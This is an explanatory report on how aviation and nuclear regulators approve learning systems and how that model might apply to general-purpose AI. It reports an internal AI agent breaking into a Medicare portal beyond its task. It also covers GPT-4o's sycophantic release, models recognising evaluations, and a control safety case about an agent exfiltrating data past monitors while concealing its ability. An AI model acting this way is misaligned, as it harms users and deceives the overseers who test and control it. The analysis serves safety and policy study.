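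People may hide mistakes if reporting them leads to punishment, so NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation since 1976. NASA removes the reporter's identity before sharing a report, and the FAA generally waives penalties for an accidental violation if the person reports it within ten days and it did not involve a crime or an accident. NASA's promise of confidentiality is easier to believe because it does not regulate airlines.

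Accident investigators are independent too. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American aviation accidents but doesn't write the rules or certify aircraft, so it can criticise the FAA as well as the manufacturer. Under international rules, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent future accidents, and other proceedings decide blame and liability.

The 737 MAX shows that good information does not guarantee a quick response. Within days of the Lion Air crash, investigators had evidence of the faulty sensor data and the FAA had warned pilots. In December 2018, the FAA estimated that the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and a second MAX crashed three months later.

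A conventional flight recorder stores measurements such as speed and altitude, but not necessarily the camera images that a vision model received. To reproduce a learned component's mistake, an investigator needs those inputs and the exact version that was running. An operator who updates the component every week therefore has to archive every version, including any that only part of the fleet received.

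### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

General-purpose AI has no comparable reporting system. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, after failing to get non-public data from another government body. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models. It retrieved both public and non-public data from the portal. OpenAI told the government that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records or personal information.

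| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | Agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Agency staff confirm the vulnerability | 88 |

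If the European 72-hour rule had applied to OpenAI from 12 August, the company would have had to report by 15 August, 26 days before it sent its email. But the rule would not have shortened the first 54 days, because a reporting deadline starts only when somebody becomes aware of the incident. OpenAI found the incident in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. Only better monitoring at the time could have revealed it in June.

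OpenAI also emailed the report to the wrong address, one meant for security tips from the public, where it went unnoticed for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office did not learn of the breach until nine days after the email. European aviation law avoids this kind of delay by making each country designate an authority to receive reports.

Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026) reports the government's anger at the delay. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and accepted that it should have responded better. The government ordered a review, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, which has a section on reporting obligations.

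The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations in November. The recommendations call for officials to consider time limits for reporting such incidents but create no duty by themselves, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports that the prime minister went further the same day, promising compulsory breach reporting, independent checks of the most advanced models and a new safety regulator. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

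### How often developers can update

The existing procedures work best when an update leaves the component's task, inputs, authority and operating domain unchanged, and other equipment contains the update's worst effects. An aircraft maker could argue that such a change is minor, and a reactor operator could pass the eight tests with an evaluation much like the last one. Retraining for better accuracy within the same domain also fits a predetermined plan, if a test of reasonable size can measure the accuracy that matters. A new sensor, a larger range of commands or a new use needs fresh approval, as Boeing's changes to MCAS did, however small the change to the software.

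The limit on frequency comes partly from the time that approval takes. If a team needs three months to assess each version and works on one at a time, it can approve four a year. A predetermined plan removes much of this delay, but it does not make failures in service appear any faster. In the fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each version gathers fewer hours as updates become more frequent:

| Time between updates | Fleet hours per version | Rarest failure whose doubling would probably show before the next update |
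|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 million | 1 in 300,000 hours |
| 1 month | 250,000 | 1 in 25,000 hours |
| 1 week | 58,000 | 1 in 5,800 hours |
| 1 day | 8,200 | 1 in 820 hours |

If major failures occur at the highest rate aviation allows, this fleet could support about three updates a year. With monthly updates, the operator would usually replace a version before anyone could tell that it had doubled the rate of these failures. A fleet ten times larger could support ten times as many updates. For hazardous and catastrophic failures, even yearly updates are far too frequent to detect such a change by counting failures, so safety has to depend on evidence gathered before release and on independent protection.

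Weekly updates are reasonable for a component whose mistakes are frequent, easy to see and harmless by themselves, such as one that suggests maintenance jobs for an engineer to check. But international rules call for a final accident report within 12 months if possible, and by then the fleet would be about 50 versions ahead of the one under investigation. Someone would have to replay the recorded inputs through the current version to find out whether it still had the fault.

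## Approving a system that keeps learning in operation

These update procedures all depend on testing each version before it enters service. A system that learns in operation may produce a new version during a flight. The FAA regards such systems as a research topic and wants assurance to cover the learning itself. Its roadmap suggests that new rules may be needed, such as active monitoring of performance or "recurrent certification", but does not explain how either would work. The only use of learning over time that the roadmap describes favorably is a maintenance tool that compares a part with a computer model of it, where a mistake need not affect an aircraft in flight.

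Engineers have nevertheless flown controllers that adjust themselves since the 1950s, mostly on research aircraft.

### The X-15

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that climbed as high as 354,200 feet, where the air is too thin for tail surfaces to have any effect. As the aircraft descended, the air thickened quickly, so the same tail movement turned it much harder.

A flight controller compares the rotation the pilot asked for with the actual rotation and multiplies the difference by a number called the gain. Suppose it corrects the error in steps, with a gain g and a tail effectiveness b:

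new error = (1 − gb) × old error

With g = 10 and b = 0.1, the error vanishes in one step. If the air thickens until b = 0.3, each error is −2 times the previous one, so the aircraft swings twice as far the other way at every step until the tail surfaces reach their limit of travel or speed.

The MH-96 controller, built by Honeywell and fitted to one of the three X-15s, found a suitable gain without using air data. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), it raised the gain until the control system began to oscillate slightly, then lowered it when the oscillation exceeded a set size. It did this separately for pitch, roll and yaw, so it adjusted only three numbers, each between a fixed minimum and maximum.

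The MH-96 flew 65 times, and its pilots considered it better than the fixed-gain system for flights out of the atmosphere. Its designers did not need accurate aerodynamic data. It still worked when engineers coated one side of the tail with half an inch of experimental material. But the gain was often wrong. Electrical noise and turbulence could drive it too low. Large pilot commands could overload the electronics and mask the oscillation the controller was meant to detect, so the gain rose when it should have fallen. On two flights the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll.

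On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams took the aircraft up for a series of experiments. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, gives a timeline of the flight. One minute after launch, a motor in a wingtip experiment began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electronics. Adams reported warning lights, but ground controllers kept telling him he was on course and looking good. The aircraft drifted sideways and entered a spin, which *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) places at about 230,000 feet and near Mach 5. Adams came out of the spin half a minute later in an inverted dive. Seven seconds after that, the MH-96 began to oscillate and drove the tail surfaces back and forth at their top speed of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds later, and Adams died.

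Forces from the MH-96's oscillation destroyed the aircraft, although the MH-96 did not start this chain of events. Adams was supposed to disengage it when he switched to manual control. Barshi and colleagues find that he apparently forgot, and that disengaging it would probably have prevented the oscillation. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes this as the only aerospace accident to kill a crew member on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. Having only one such accident is weak evidence that adaptive control is safe, since few vehicles with it have carried people.

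Engineers already knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate near its maximum gain, but considered this harmless. NASA (2015) reports that a mathematical technique from the early twentieth century explains the oscillation, and that designers who relied only on simulation might have missed it. The fixed maximum gave little protection because a gain that suited thin air was dangerous in the denser air at lower altitudes. A limit on what a controller may learn therefore has to change with the flight conditions.

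### Neural networks on an F-15

NASA later tested neural networks on a heavily modified F-15 fighter. A NASA fact sheet describes two generations, both designed to learn in flight. The first was meant to map the aerodynamic changes caused by simulated failures and pass this information to the flight controls. The second responded only to the difference between the motion the pilot commanded and the aircraft's actual motion, and did not need to identify what had failed.

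Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, describe three small networks with a total of 23 adjustable weights. Eighty times a second, the program changed each weight in proportion to the current error and to the input that the weight multiplied. It also pulled the weights slightly back towards zero to stop them from growing. Each weight had an upper and lower limit. A "dead zone" stopped the networks from adapting to small errors. The engineers set this zone at 120% of the errors they saw in simulated manoeuvres.

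To test the networks, the engineers froze the left half of the horizontal tail by computer command. A pitch command then produced only half the usual pitching force, and it also rolled the aircraft. Two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling from 1 (best) to 10. A rating of 7 means that the pilot cannot do the task adequately with any tolerable amount of effort. With no failure, both pilots gave a 2 for precise position-keeping. With the failure, they gave these ratings:

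| Left tail surface frozen at | Pilot | Without learning | With learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its normal position | A | 5, then 3 on a later flight | 3 |
| Its normal position | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2 degrees away | A | 3 | 2 |
| 2 degrees away | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4 degrees away | A | 3 | 3 |
| 4 degrees away | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

The networks generally made the aircraft respond better in pitch, and in one case they cut the unwanted roll by 30%. But they also made the aircraft tend to rock from side to side as pilot B tried to correct it. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced this to a weight that fed roll commands into pitch. Another weight could have cancelled the effect, but it barely changed, because the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone, which was meant to keep the network from learning too much, even while the aircraft was rocking. A smaller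 dead zone would have let the network correct the problem, at the risk of making it too sensitive.

The pilots were learning too. Pilot A's rating of the same failure improved from 5 to 3 with practice, without help from the network. The pilots had begun to push the stick diagonally without realising it, which changed the signals the networks learned from. Bosworth noted this interaction between the pilot's adaptation and the system's. It makes testing harder because the same learning program may settle on different weights with different pilots.

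The networks ran on a research computer with no backup, so the aircraft's main flight computers had to be able to disconnect them and return to the conventional controls. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, by Larson, Burken and colleagues, explains how engineers did this for an improved version. One monitor disconnected the network whenever the aircraft left a permitted range of speeds, heights, angles and accelerations. This was not enough, because in a simulation where the network suddenly commanded full pitch, the monitor tripped at 6 g but momentum carried the aircraft on to about 10.5 g.

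The engineers added a "floating limiter", which let the network's commands change quickly for a moment but not keep pushing in one direction. If a command persisted, the limiter held it back and switched off the network's learning. If it continued for another 0.1 to 0.25 seconds, the conventional controls took over. The limiter kept the simulated aircraft to about 2.3 g. The team simulated a sudden full command at every half-second point in each manoeuvre, so a 20-second manoeuvre needed 40 simulations. In a few of them the limiter was too strict and disconnected the network almost as soon as it engaged. This run-time assurance depended on having an adequate conventional controller to return to.

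### What a stability proof guarantees

For some adaptive controllers, engineers can prove something about every version that the learning might produce. Suppose damage makes an aircraft tend to roll. The unwanted roll rate x grows at a rate ax, where nobody knows a. The controller pushes back with strength k, and learns k as it goes:

rate of change of x = (a − k)x

rate of change of k = γx²

The number γ sets the speed of learning. While the aircraft is rolling, k increases, and once k exceeds a the roll dies away. To prove that this always works, engineers define a quantity V that combines the roll with the distance between k and some adequate value k*, here a + 1:

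V = x²/2 + (k − k*)²/2γ

From the two learning equations, they can calculate how V changes:

rate of change of V = (a − k)x² + (k − k*)x² = (a − k*)x² = −x²

The learned value k has cancelled out. V can never increase, so neither x nor k can grow without limit, and the roll rate eventually falls to zero. This argument, called a Lyapunov proof, comes closer than anything else to what the FAA wants, because it covers the learning process without anyone having to examine each value of k.

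The proof guarantees that the roll will end, but it may still allow the roll rate to rise well above its starting value first, which also matters to a pilot. Suppose a is 3, the roll rate starts at 2 degrees per second, and k starts at zero. With γ = 1, V starts at 10, so the roll rate can never exceed √20, or about 4.5 degrees per second. If the controller learns ten times more slowly, V starts at 82 and the limit rises to 12.8 degrees per second.

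The proof also assumes that measurements are exact and that the control surfaces respond instantly, without limit and in the expected direction. If sensor noise makes x² average 0.01 in steady flight and γ = 1, k will rise by 36 every hour although nothing is wrong. Real control surfaces lag behind their commands, and a high gain combined with a lag can produce the kind of oscillation that destroyed the X-15. Engineers therefore add dead zones and limits like those on the F-15, and usually prove only that the error stays within some range. Larson and colleagues cite a proof of this kind for the F-15 controller. A small error within that range can still annoy the pilot, as the rocking in roll did.

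#### Controllers designed around a proof

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, designed a replacement for the MH-96 with a stability proof. The new controller allows for the limits of the control surfaces and caps the size of the learned parameters. In a simulation of the X-15, they cut the effectiveness of one tail surface by 80%. Their reconstruction of the MH-96 lost control, while the new controller completed the flight.

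Their conclusion that all of the X-15's flights would have been safe with such a controller is stronger than the simulation supports. They chose the 80% loss to represent the electrical disturbance, and their model did not reproduce Adams's recovery from the spin. The proof also applies only near a planned flight path, which a spinning aircraft has left. A better controller would not have corrected Adams's instruments or made the ground controllers abort the flight.

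Orr and VanZwieten write in *Robust, Practical Adaptive Control for Launch Vehicles* that few adaptive control designs reach service because, for many of them, the stability analysis is intractable on a realistic model or does not fit traditional certification requirements.

The controller for NASA's Space Launch System, the rocket for its crewed Moon missions, is deliberately simpler. Engineers design a conventional controller with fixed gains, and an adaptive part adjusts its overall strength, raising it when the rocket strays too far from its intended attitude and lowering it when unwanted vibrations appear. Without adaptation, the rocket still has a complete conventional controller. Engineers can check stability at each permitted strength with ordinary methods, though they need further analysis for a strength that changes during flight. In 2013, NASA tested the software on more than 100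 trajectories, using an F/A-18 flown to imitate the rocket. NASA was interested in adaptive control partly because, judging by launch records from 1990 to 2002, better guidance and control might have mitigated over 40% of the failures caused by other malfunctions.

#### Why the proof does not cover a deep network

The proof about the rolling aircraft works because k has a simple, known effect on x and the controller can measure its error immediately. In a deep network, the effect of each parameter depends on thousands or millions of others. Changing one parameter to reduce the current error may increase the error in another situation, so engineers usually have no quantity like V that they know will never increase.

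Control theorists, including Warren Dixon's group at the University of Florida, have proved bounds for some controllers that contain deep networks. These results concern keeping a measured quantity, such as roll rate, close to a target. A camera system that learns to find runways has no such measurement. If it mistakes a taxiway for a runway, nothing on board supplies the right answer at that moment, and the system may learn from the mistake as if it had been correct. A proof that its parameters stay within limits would not help much, because a network with parameters within those limits can still misidentify taxiways.

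### The agents on the X-62A

Learned agents have performed a much harder task in the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 used by the US Air Force Test Pilot School. In a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, developers used reinforcement learning in simulators to train agents for air combat. The agents first flew the aircraft in December 2022, and in September 2023 they fought mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. DARPA announced in April 2024 that the team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 flights.

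Two safety pilots aboard the X-62A could take control at any time, but according to DARPA they did not have to during the dogfights. That is impressive for such a demanding task, but a few dozen hours of flight can support only a modest claim about failure rates. The agents learned on the ground. Developers changed them between flights, sometimes very quickly, but each flew as a frozen model. The programme therefore provides evidence about fast updates with a human fallback, but almost none about learning in flight.

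### Examining people who keep learning

Aviation and nuclear regulators already approve pilots and reactor operators, who go on learning throughout their careers. No regulator can inspect a pilot's brain or trace a decision to a requirement. It examines the person's performance and then examines it again at intervals. The standard American requirements are:

| | Airline captain | Reactor operator |
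|---|---|---|
| Before the first licence | Usually 1,500 flight hours, a written test and a flight test, plus a qualification for the aircraft type | A written examination and an operating test for a particular plant |
| Regular checks | Proficiency check every 12 months, with another check or simulator training halfway between; a check on an ordinary route every 12 months | Operating test every year and a written examination at least every two years |
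| Medical examination | Every 12 months, or every 6 months from the age of 40 | Every two years |
| Recent practice | Three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days | At least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter |
| Expiry | None, but the captain may not fly without current checks | Six years, renewable |

Many American airlines use an alternative training programme that has different intervals and requires FAA approval. In Britain, the company that holds a nuclear site licence appoints its own authorised operators, under conditions that ONR enforces.

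Some researchers want to approve machines in a similar way. Missy Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, proposed in 2019 adapting human licensing examinations to autonomous systems. An examination can assess a learned system even if nobody can explain its internal workings. It also tests the whole task, including situations that the designers did not write requirements for. A student pilot may fly alone only within limits that an instructor sets, and gains wider privileges with experience. Regulators could place similar restrictions on a learning system at first.

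In its roadmap, the FAA warns against treating AI as a person, though it does not discuss licensing directly. It says AI can perform autopilot functions but cannot be a copilot. Pilots who think of a system as a person may expect it to fail as a colleague would, or think they can reason with it. The agency also worries about who is responsible. A licensed captain is responsible for the flight and can lose the licence for breaking the rules. Software cannot be held responsible, so the FAA holds the designer responsible unless the law provides otherwise. Recurrent certification could avoid this problem if a company held the certificate.

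#### How much an examination proves

If a pilot candidate handles 20 simulator scenarios without a mistake, the record alone shows with 95% confidence only that the candidate would fail fewer than 14% of similar scenarios. That is too weak to justify trusting the candidate with passengers, but examiners accept it because they already know a great deal about people. Someone who can land in rain and can land in a crosswind can probably land when there are both, and will not mistake a lake for a runway.

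Examiners have no such background knowledge about a learned system. Its errors may be unrelated to what a person would find difficult, so success on hard scenarios is weak evidence that it will handle easy ones. A developer can partly compensate by testing the system on tens of thousands of simulated scenarios, more than any pilot could complete. But this is ordinary statistical testing again, and its results depend on the simulator and the choice of scenarios.

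Copies of a model also share its weaknesses. Suppose 1% of candidates who pass have a dangerous weakness that the examination missed. In an airline with 1,000 pilots, about ten will have one, and if the weaknesses are independent, both members of a two-person crew will have one on only about one flight in 10,000. If the airline instead installs two copies of one model on every aircraft, there is a 1% chance that all the copies have the same weakness. Letting each copy learn separately would make them less alike, but the regulator would then have to examine a thousand systems.

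Developers can also train for the test. In 2012, Nevada gave a Google self-driving car a road test before licensing it for public roads. The journalist Mark Harris later reported in *IEEE Spectrum* that Google had chosen the route and set limits on the road and weather conditions. People prepare for tests too, and some airlines have moved away from repeating the same few emergencies because crews learned to expect them. But practising engine failures usually makes someone a better pilot in general, while a network trained on the examination scenarios may improve only on those. Examiners would therefore need a large supply of secret scenarios and would have to replace them after use.

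#### How often to repeat it

A yearly or half-yearly check works for pilots because their skills change slowly. The F-15's networks could change 80 times a second. If an aircraft with such a controller flew 1,500 hours between half-yearly checks, its networks could change 432 million times, and the version that passed the last check might have been replaced within minutes.

The operator could instead test the system automatically after each flight and restore the last approved version if it failed. But if every change has to pass before the next flight, the system is a frozen model with very frequent updates, and regulators can treat it as one. This would be the better choice for most tasks. For example, a camera system gains little from learning about a new runway during the landing, and its developers can check the update on the ground.

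Learning within a flight is most valuable when adaptation cannot wait until landing, as after damage to a wing. A recurrent examination of a controller that learns in flight should test how it learns as well as what it has learned. Examiners could start the controller from its approved state, simulate thousands of failures with different pilots, and record how far the aircraft strayed each time and whether the fallback took over soon enough. If the controller started every flight from that approved state, the results would remain relevant until somebody changed the learning program, its limits or the aircraft.

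## Applying the model to general-purpose AI

A flight controller performs one task, whether it learns before approval or during the flight. A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind chatbots and software agents, can write a poem, comment on a rash or operate a company's computers, and the customer rather than the developer chooses the task. Some researchers and lawmakers nevertheless want governments to regulate these models roughly as they regulate aircraft and nuclear reactors.

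### The case for an expert agency

*When code isn't law* (Judge, Nitzberg and Russell, 2025) concedes that nobody can analyse, specify or audit a deep-learning system against regulations as engineers did with earlier technologies, because its behaviour emerges from training rather than design. It argues that governments should still keep expert agencies, which have succeeded in aviation and nuclear power, and that policymakers should contain the risks of today's opaque models while supporting research into models that can be proved safe. According to a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2024), this will probably require consolidated authority, licensing, disclosure of training data and modelling, formal verification, and the capacity to intervene rapidly.

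Auditors can check a model's data records, its test results and who approved its release, even though they can't trace its behaviour to its parameters. EASA's learning assurance relies on checks of this kind, so the premise is a little too strong. The point about specification is harder to answer.

The FAA combines the authority to write standards, approve designs and ground aircraft. The nearest American equivalent for AI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small Commerce Department office that tests advanced models. CAISI's annual appropriation is $15 million, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), which also describes a draft bill that would authorise $100 million. The NRC's budget, by comparison, is about $950 million. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* puts CAISI's funding at roughly a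 tenth of its British counterpart's, but praises CAISI's evaluations as rigorous. An office of that size could examine a few models well, but probably could not keep up with a dozen developers that each release several versions a year.

Licensing requires a test that an applicant can pass or fail. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a supporter of private testing bodies concedes that experts cannot yet say "when we've tested enough" to call a system safe. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the severe-risk evaluations and outside audits in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework depend on methods that do not yet exist. A regulator could still decide case by case, as the FAA does when it writes special conditions for a novel aircraft. But the FAA's engineers understand the physics of the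 new design and usually have years to consider it.

Lawmakers would also have to decide which step should require a licence. An airliner needs its certificate before it carries passengers, but an AI model can do damage before any customer uses it. The OpenAI agent that broke into the Australian Medicare portal was internal, so a licence for public release would not have covered it.

Disclosure is possible now, but it would help most with human mistakes, such as letting test questions leak into the training data, and much less with predicting how a model trained on trillions of words will behave. Formal verification is still a research goal, because current tools work poorly on transformers even less than a millionth of the size of the largest language models.

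Intervention may be easier than in aviation when a developer runs a model on its own servers, because the developer can withdraw the model from every user at once. The AI Kill Switch Act, a July 2026 bill, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical capability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). But if a developer publishes a model's parameters for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies, so any effective check has to come before publication.

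### An approval file for a chatbot

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began restoring the old version three days later and subsequently published a detailed account of its mistakes. Models have improved a great deal since, but this release has an unusually full public record, which makes it useful for working out what an aviation or nuclear approval file would have contained.

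The file would begin with the intended function. OpenAI had published a long description of how its models should behave, which included a rule against sycophancy, or telling users merely what they want to hear. No list of such rules can define the correct answer to every question, but this one was a real requirement. OpenAI's checks before release did not include a test for it. An auditor who matched each rule to its test, as under DO-178C, could have found the gap without knowing anything about the network's parameters. This part of traceability can be applied to general-purpose AI with little effort.

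OpenAI could not have declared a useful operating domain for ChatGPT, since people could ask it about almost anything. The company later wrote that it had not fully recognised how many people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier. In aviation, this would count as operating outside the approved conditions, and someone would have to assess the new use before it continued. A developer can declare a domain for a narrower product, such as an assistant that answers questions about one company's software, although the filters that keep it to that subject are imperfect.

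Researchers had described sycophancy years earlier, and OpenAI's staff had discussed it. But the company's formal process for severe risks concentrated on dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks, and sycophancy was not on its list of reasons to stop a release. Some expert testers said that the new version felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the automated tests looked good and the users in a small trial liked it. Engineers doing an aviation hazard assessment would have started with an effect on a person, such as a user in a mental health crisis who becomes convinced that everyone is plotting against them, and worked back to what the model might do to cause it. They would have found that hazard, but nobody can be confident of listing all the others for a product with so many uses.

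Engineers work out a component's assurance level from its place in a larger system. GPT-4o had no fixed place, since the same version suggested recipes and answered questions about medication. If the most dangerous use sets the level, every chatbot needs level A, the strictest. A regulator could instead grade each use, so that a company building a medical product on the model has to supply the extra evidence. That works for business customers, but members of the public also put serious questions directly to the chatbot, and then there is no product builder to supply that evidence.

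With half a billion users, OpenAI had enough failure data to know within two days of the release that something was wrong, which no aircraft fleet could match. The evidence from before the release was misleading, however. The update had given more weight in training to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often like flattery. Rare failures are also as hard to measure as they are in aviation. If testers read 3,000 conversations and find no dangerous answers, the rule of three shows only that the rate is probably below about one in 1,000. At that rate, a service that answers a billion messages a day could still give a million dangerous answers.

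A language model may also behave differently when it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could distinguish test conversations from real ones much better than chance. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software recognised the test and cut emissions. A language model could do something similar without anyone programming it to, and more testing of the same kind would not reveal it.

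GPT-4o had no stable design to approve. OpenAI had made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in less than a year. The company thought the changes in the April update, each of which had looked beneficial, might together have caused the model's flattery. The chatbot's memory of past conversations sometimes made the flattery worse. On 27 April, OpenAI reduced it by rewriting the model's standing instructions, without changing any parameters. An approval would therefore have to cover the model, instructions, memory and tools together, and specify which changes to any of them would require a new review.

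OpenAI afterwards promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to block a release over bad behaviour even when it could not precisely measure the problem. Aviation regulators also wrote much of their rulebook after accidents revealed hazards. A regulator would be less comfortable waiting for an accident with a model that could help somebody make a weapon.

### Safety cases in place of a fixed standard

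When nobody can write a standard in advance, a regulator can ask the developer for a safety case, as ONR asks the operator of a reactor. The author of the case starts with a main claim, such as "this reactor can be shut down safely after an earthquake," divides it into smaller claims, explains why these together establish the main one, and attaches evidence to each.

A British nuclear site licence has 36 standard conditions. One requires the operator to have arrangements for producing and assessing safety cases, and another requires it to derive from the safety case the limits within which staff must run the plant. Company reviewers who did not write the case check it before the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) does. At certain hold points, such as before nuclear fuel arrives on site, the operator cannot proceed until ONR agrees. An AI regulator could set similar hold points before a developer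 uses a model internally and again before releasing it to the public.

Several groups have published safety case templates for AI. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) distinguish four arguments a developer might make: that the model cannot cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy despite being capable of harm, or, for far more advanced systems, that credible AI advisers judge it safe. Goemans and colleagues (2024) worked out the first argument for cyberattacks in *Safety Case Template for Frontier AI*. They list the ways a model could help attackers, choose tasks to represent each one, and argue that a model that fails the tasks lacks the ability to give that help. The argument stops working once a model succeeds at the tasks, and AI agents have since broken into real systems.

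Developers of stronger models therefore need to argue from controls. Korbak and colleagues (2025) outline such a case in *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case*, for an AI agent that works inside an AI company and might try to send out confidential data. A much simplified version, with invented figures, could look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors block nearly all attempts to send out data | Testers made a copy of the agent try 300 times, and 3 attempts got through | The real agent is more skilful than the copy |
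| The copy tried as hard as the real agent could | Specialists trained it for the task | The agent conceals its ability during training |
| The company's systems match the test | Same tools, permissions and monitors | Somebody gives the agent a new tool |
| Staff withdraw the agent after the first blocked attempt | A written procedure and regular drills | Staff dismiss the warning as a false alarm |

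Three successes in 300 attempts is a rate of 1%, with a 95% upper bound of about 2.6%. If the agent made ten attempts in a year and nobody reacted to the blocked ones, the chance of at least one success could be as high as 23%. If staff withdrew the agent after the first blocked attempt, only the first attempt would matter, and the chance would be at most 2.6%. This almost ninefold improvement depends on a claim about what staff routinely do. Setting out the argument makes it easier to notice such claims and to ask for evidence that staff would act.

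Nancy Leveson, the best-known critic of safety cases, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that they encourage confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, whereas a hazard analyst should try to show that it is dangerous. The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, probably after leaking fuel touched a hot pipe, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people who prepared it had missed the key dangers, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with thirty years of service was safe anyway.

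Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and renaming them "risk cases", to remind authors to look for risks. Other defenders, including Bloomfield and Rushby in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), ask authors to search for "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false, and to prefer evidence that would look different if the claim were false. The last column of the table above is a small attempt at this. Searching for defeaters is a good remedy when the person doing it is independent, knows the system well and can hold up the project. ONR's inspectors meet these conditions, but AI developers mostly assess their own arguments, so Leveson's criticism applies more strongly to them than to a British reactor operator.

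### What lawmakers have adopted and proposed

American states moved first. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A safety framework is a company's written account of how it will assess and reduce severe risks, so the company largely writes the rules it must follow.

Congress had three more ambitious proposals before it in early December 2026. Under each of them, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would organise evaluations of advanced AI, and the government could block dangerous models, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. They differ mainly in who examines a model and whether its developer has to wait for an answer. The EU's AI Act, which already applies, provides a comparison:

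| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Bill | Bill | Discussion draft | In force |
| Who examines models | Licensed private verifiers | Private verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies | The European Commission, or experts it appoints |
| Before release | No general approval | Approval required | Must meet government standards; Commerce may block release | No general approval |

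#### The FRONTIER Act

The original version of the FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Trahan has since revised it, dropping its ban on stronger state laws. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a figure that may need frequent revision. It places its heaviest duties on developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each must retain an independent verification organisation, a government-licensed private body that judges whether the developer's precautions are adequate. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, prefers this to writing detailed technical standards into law, because the methods can change with the technology.

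Under the July text, the verifiers would judge precautions adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $20 billion a year and has a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of causing a disaster that kills a million people. If officials value each life at $10 million, the expected loss is $10 billion a year, half the benefits, so the model passes. Yet that one-in-1,000 chance is a hundred times ONR's upper level for accidents that kill a hundred people or more. British nuclear operators also weigh costs against risks, but only when the risk is below an upper level, and the July text sets no such level.

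The rules for verifiers are stronger. A verifier can lose its licence if a model it verified proves to have inadequate precautions, unless it had identified the fault and the developer failed to act on its advice. Verifiers must be independent of the AI industry, whereas the FAA's delegates on the 737 MAX were Boeing employees. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) adds that a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary may then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for 90 days on a full one. The developer can challenge the order, and the Secretary must justify it.

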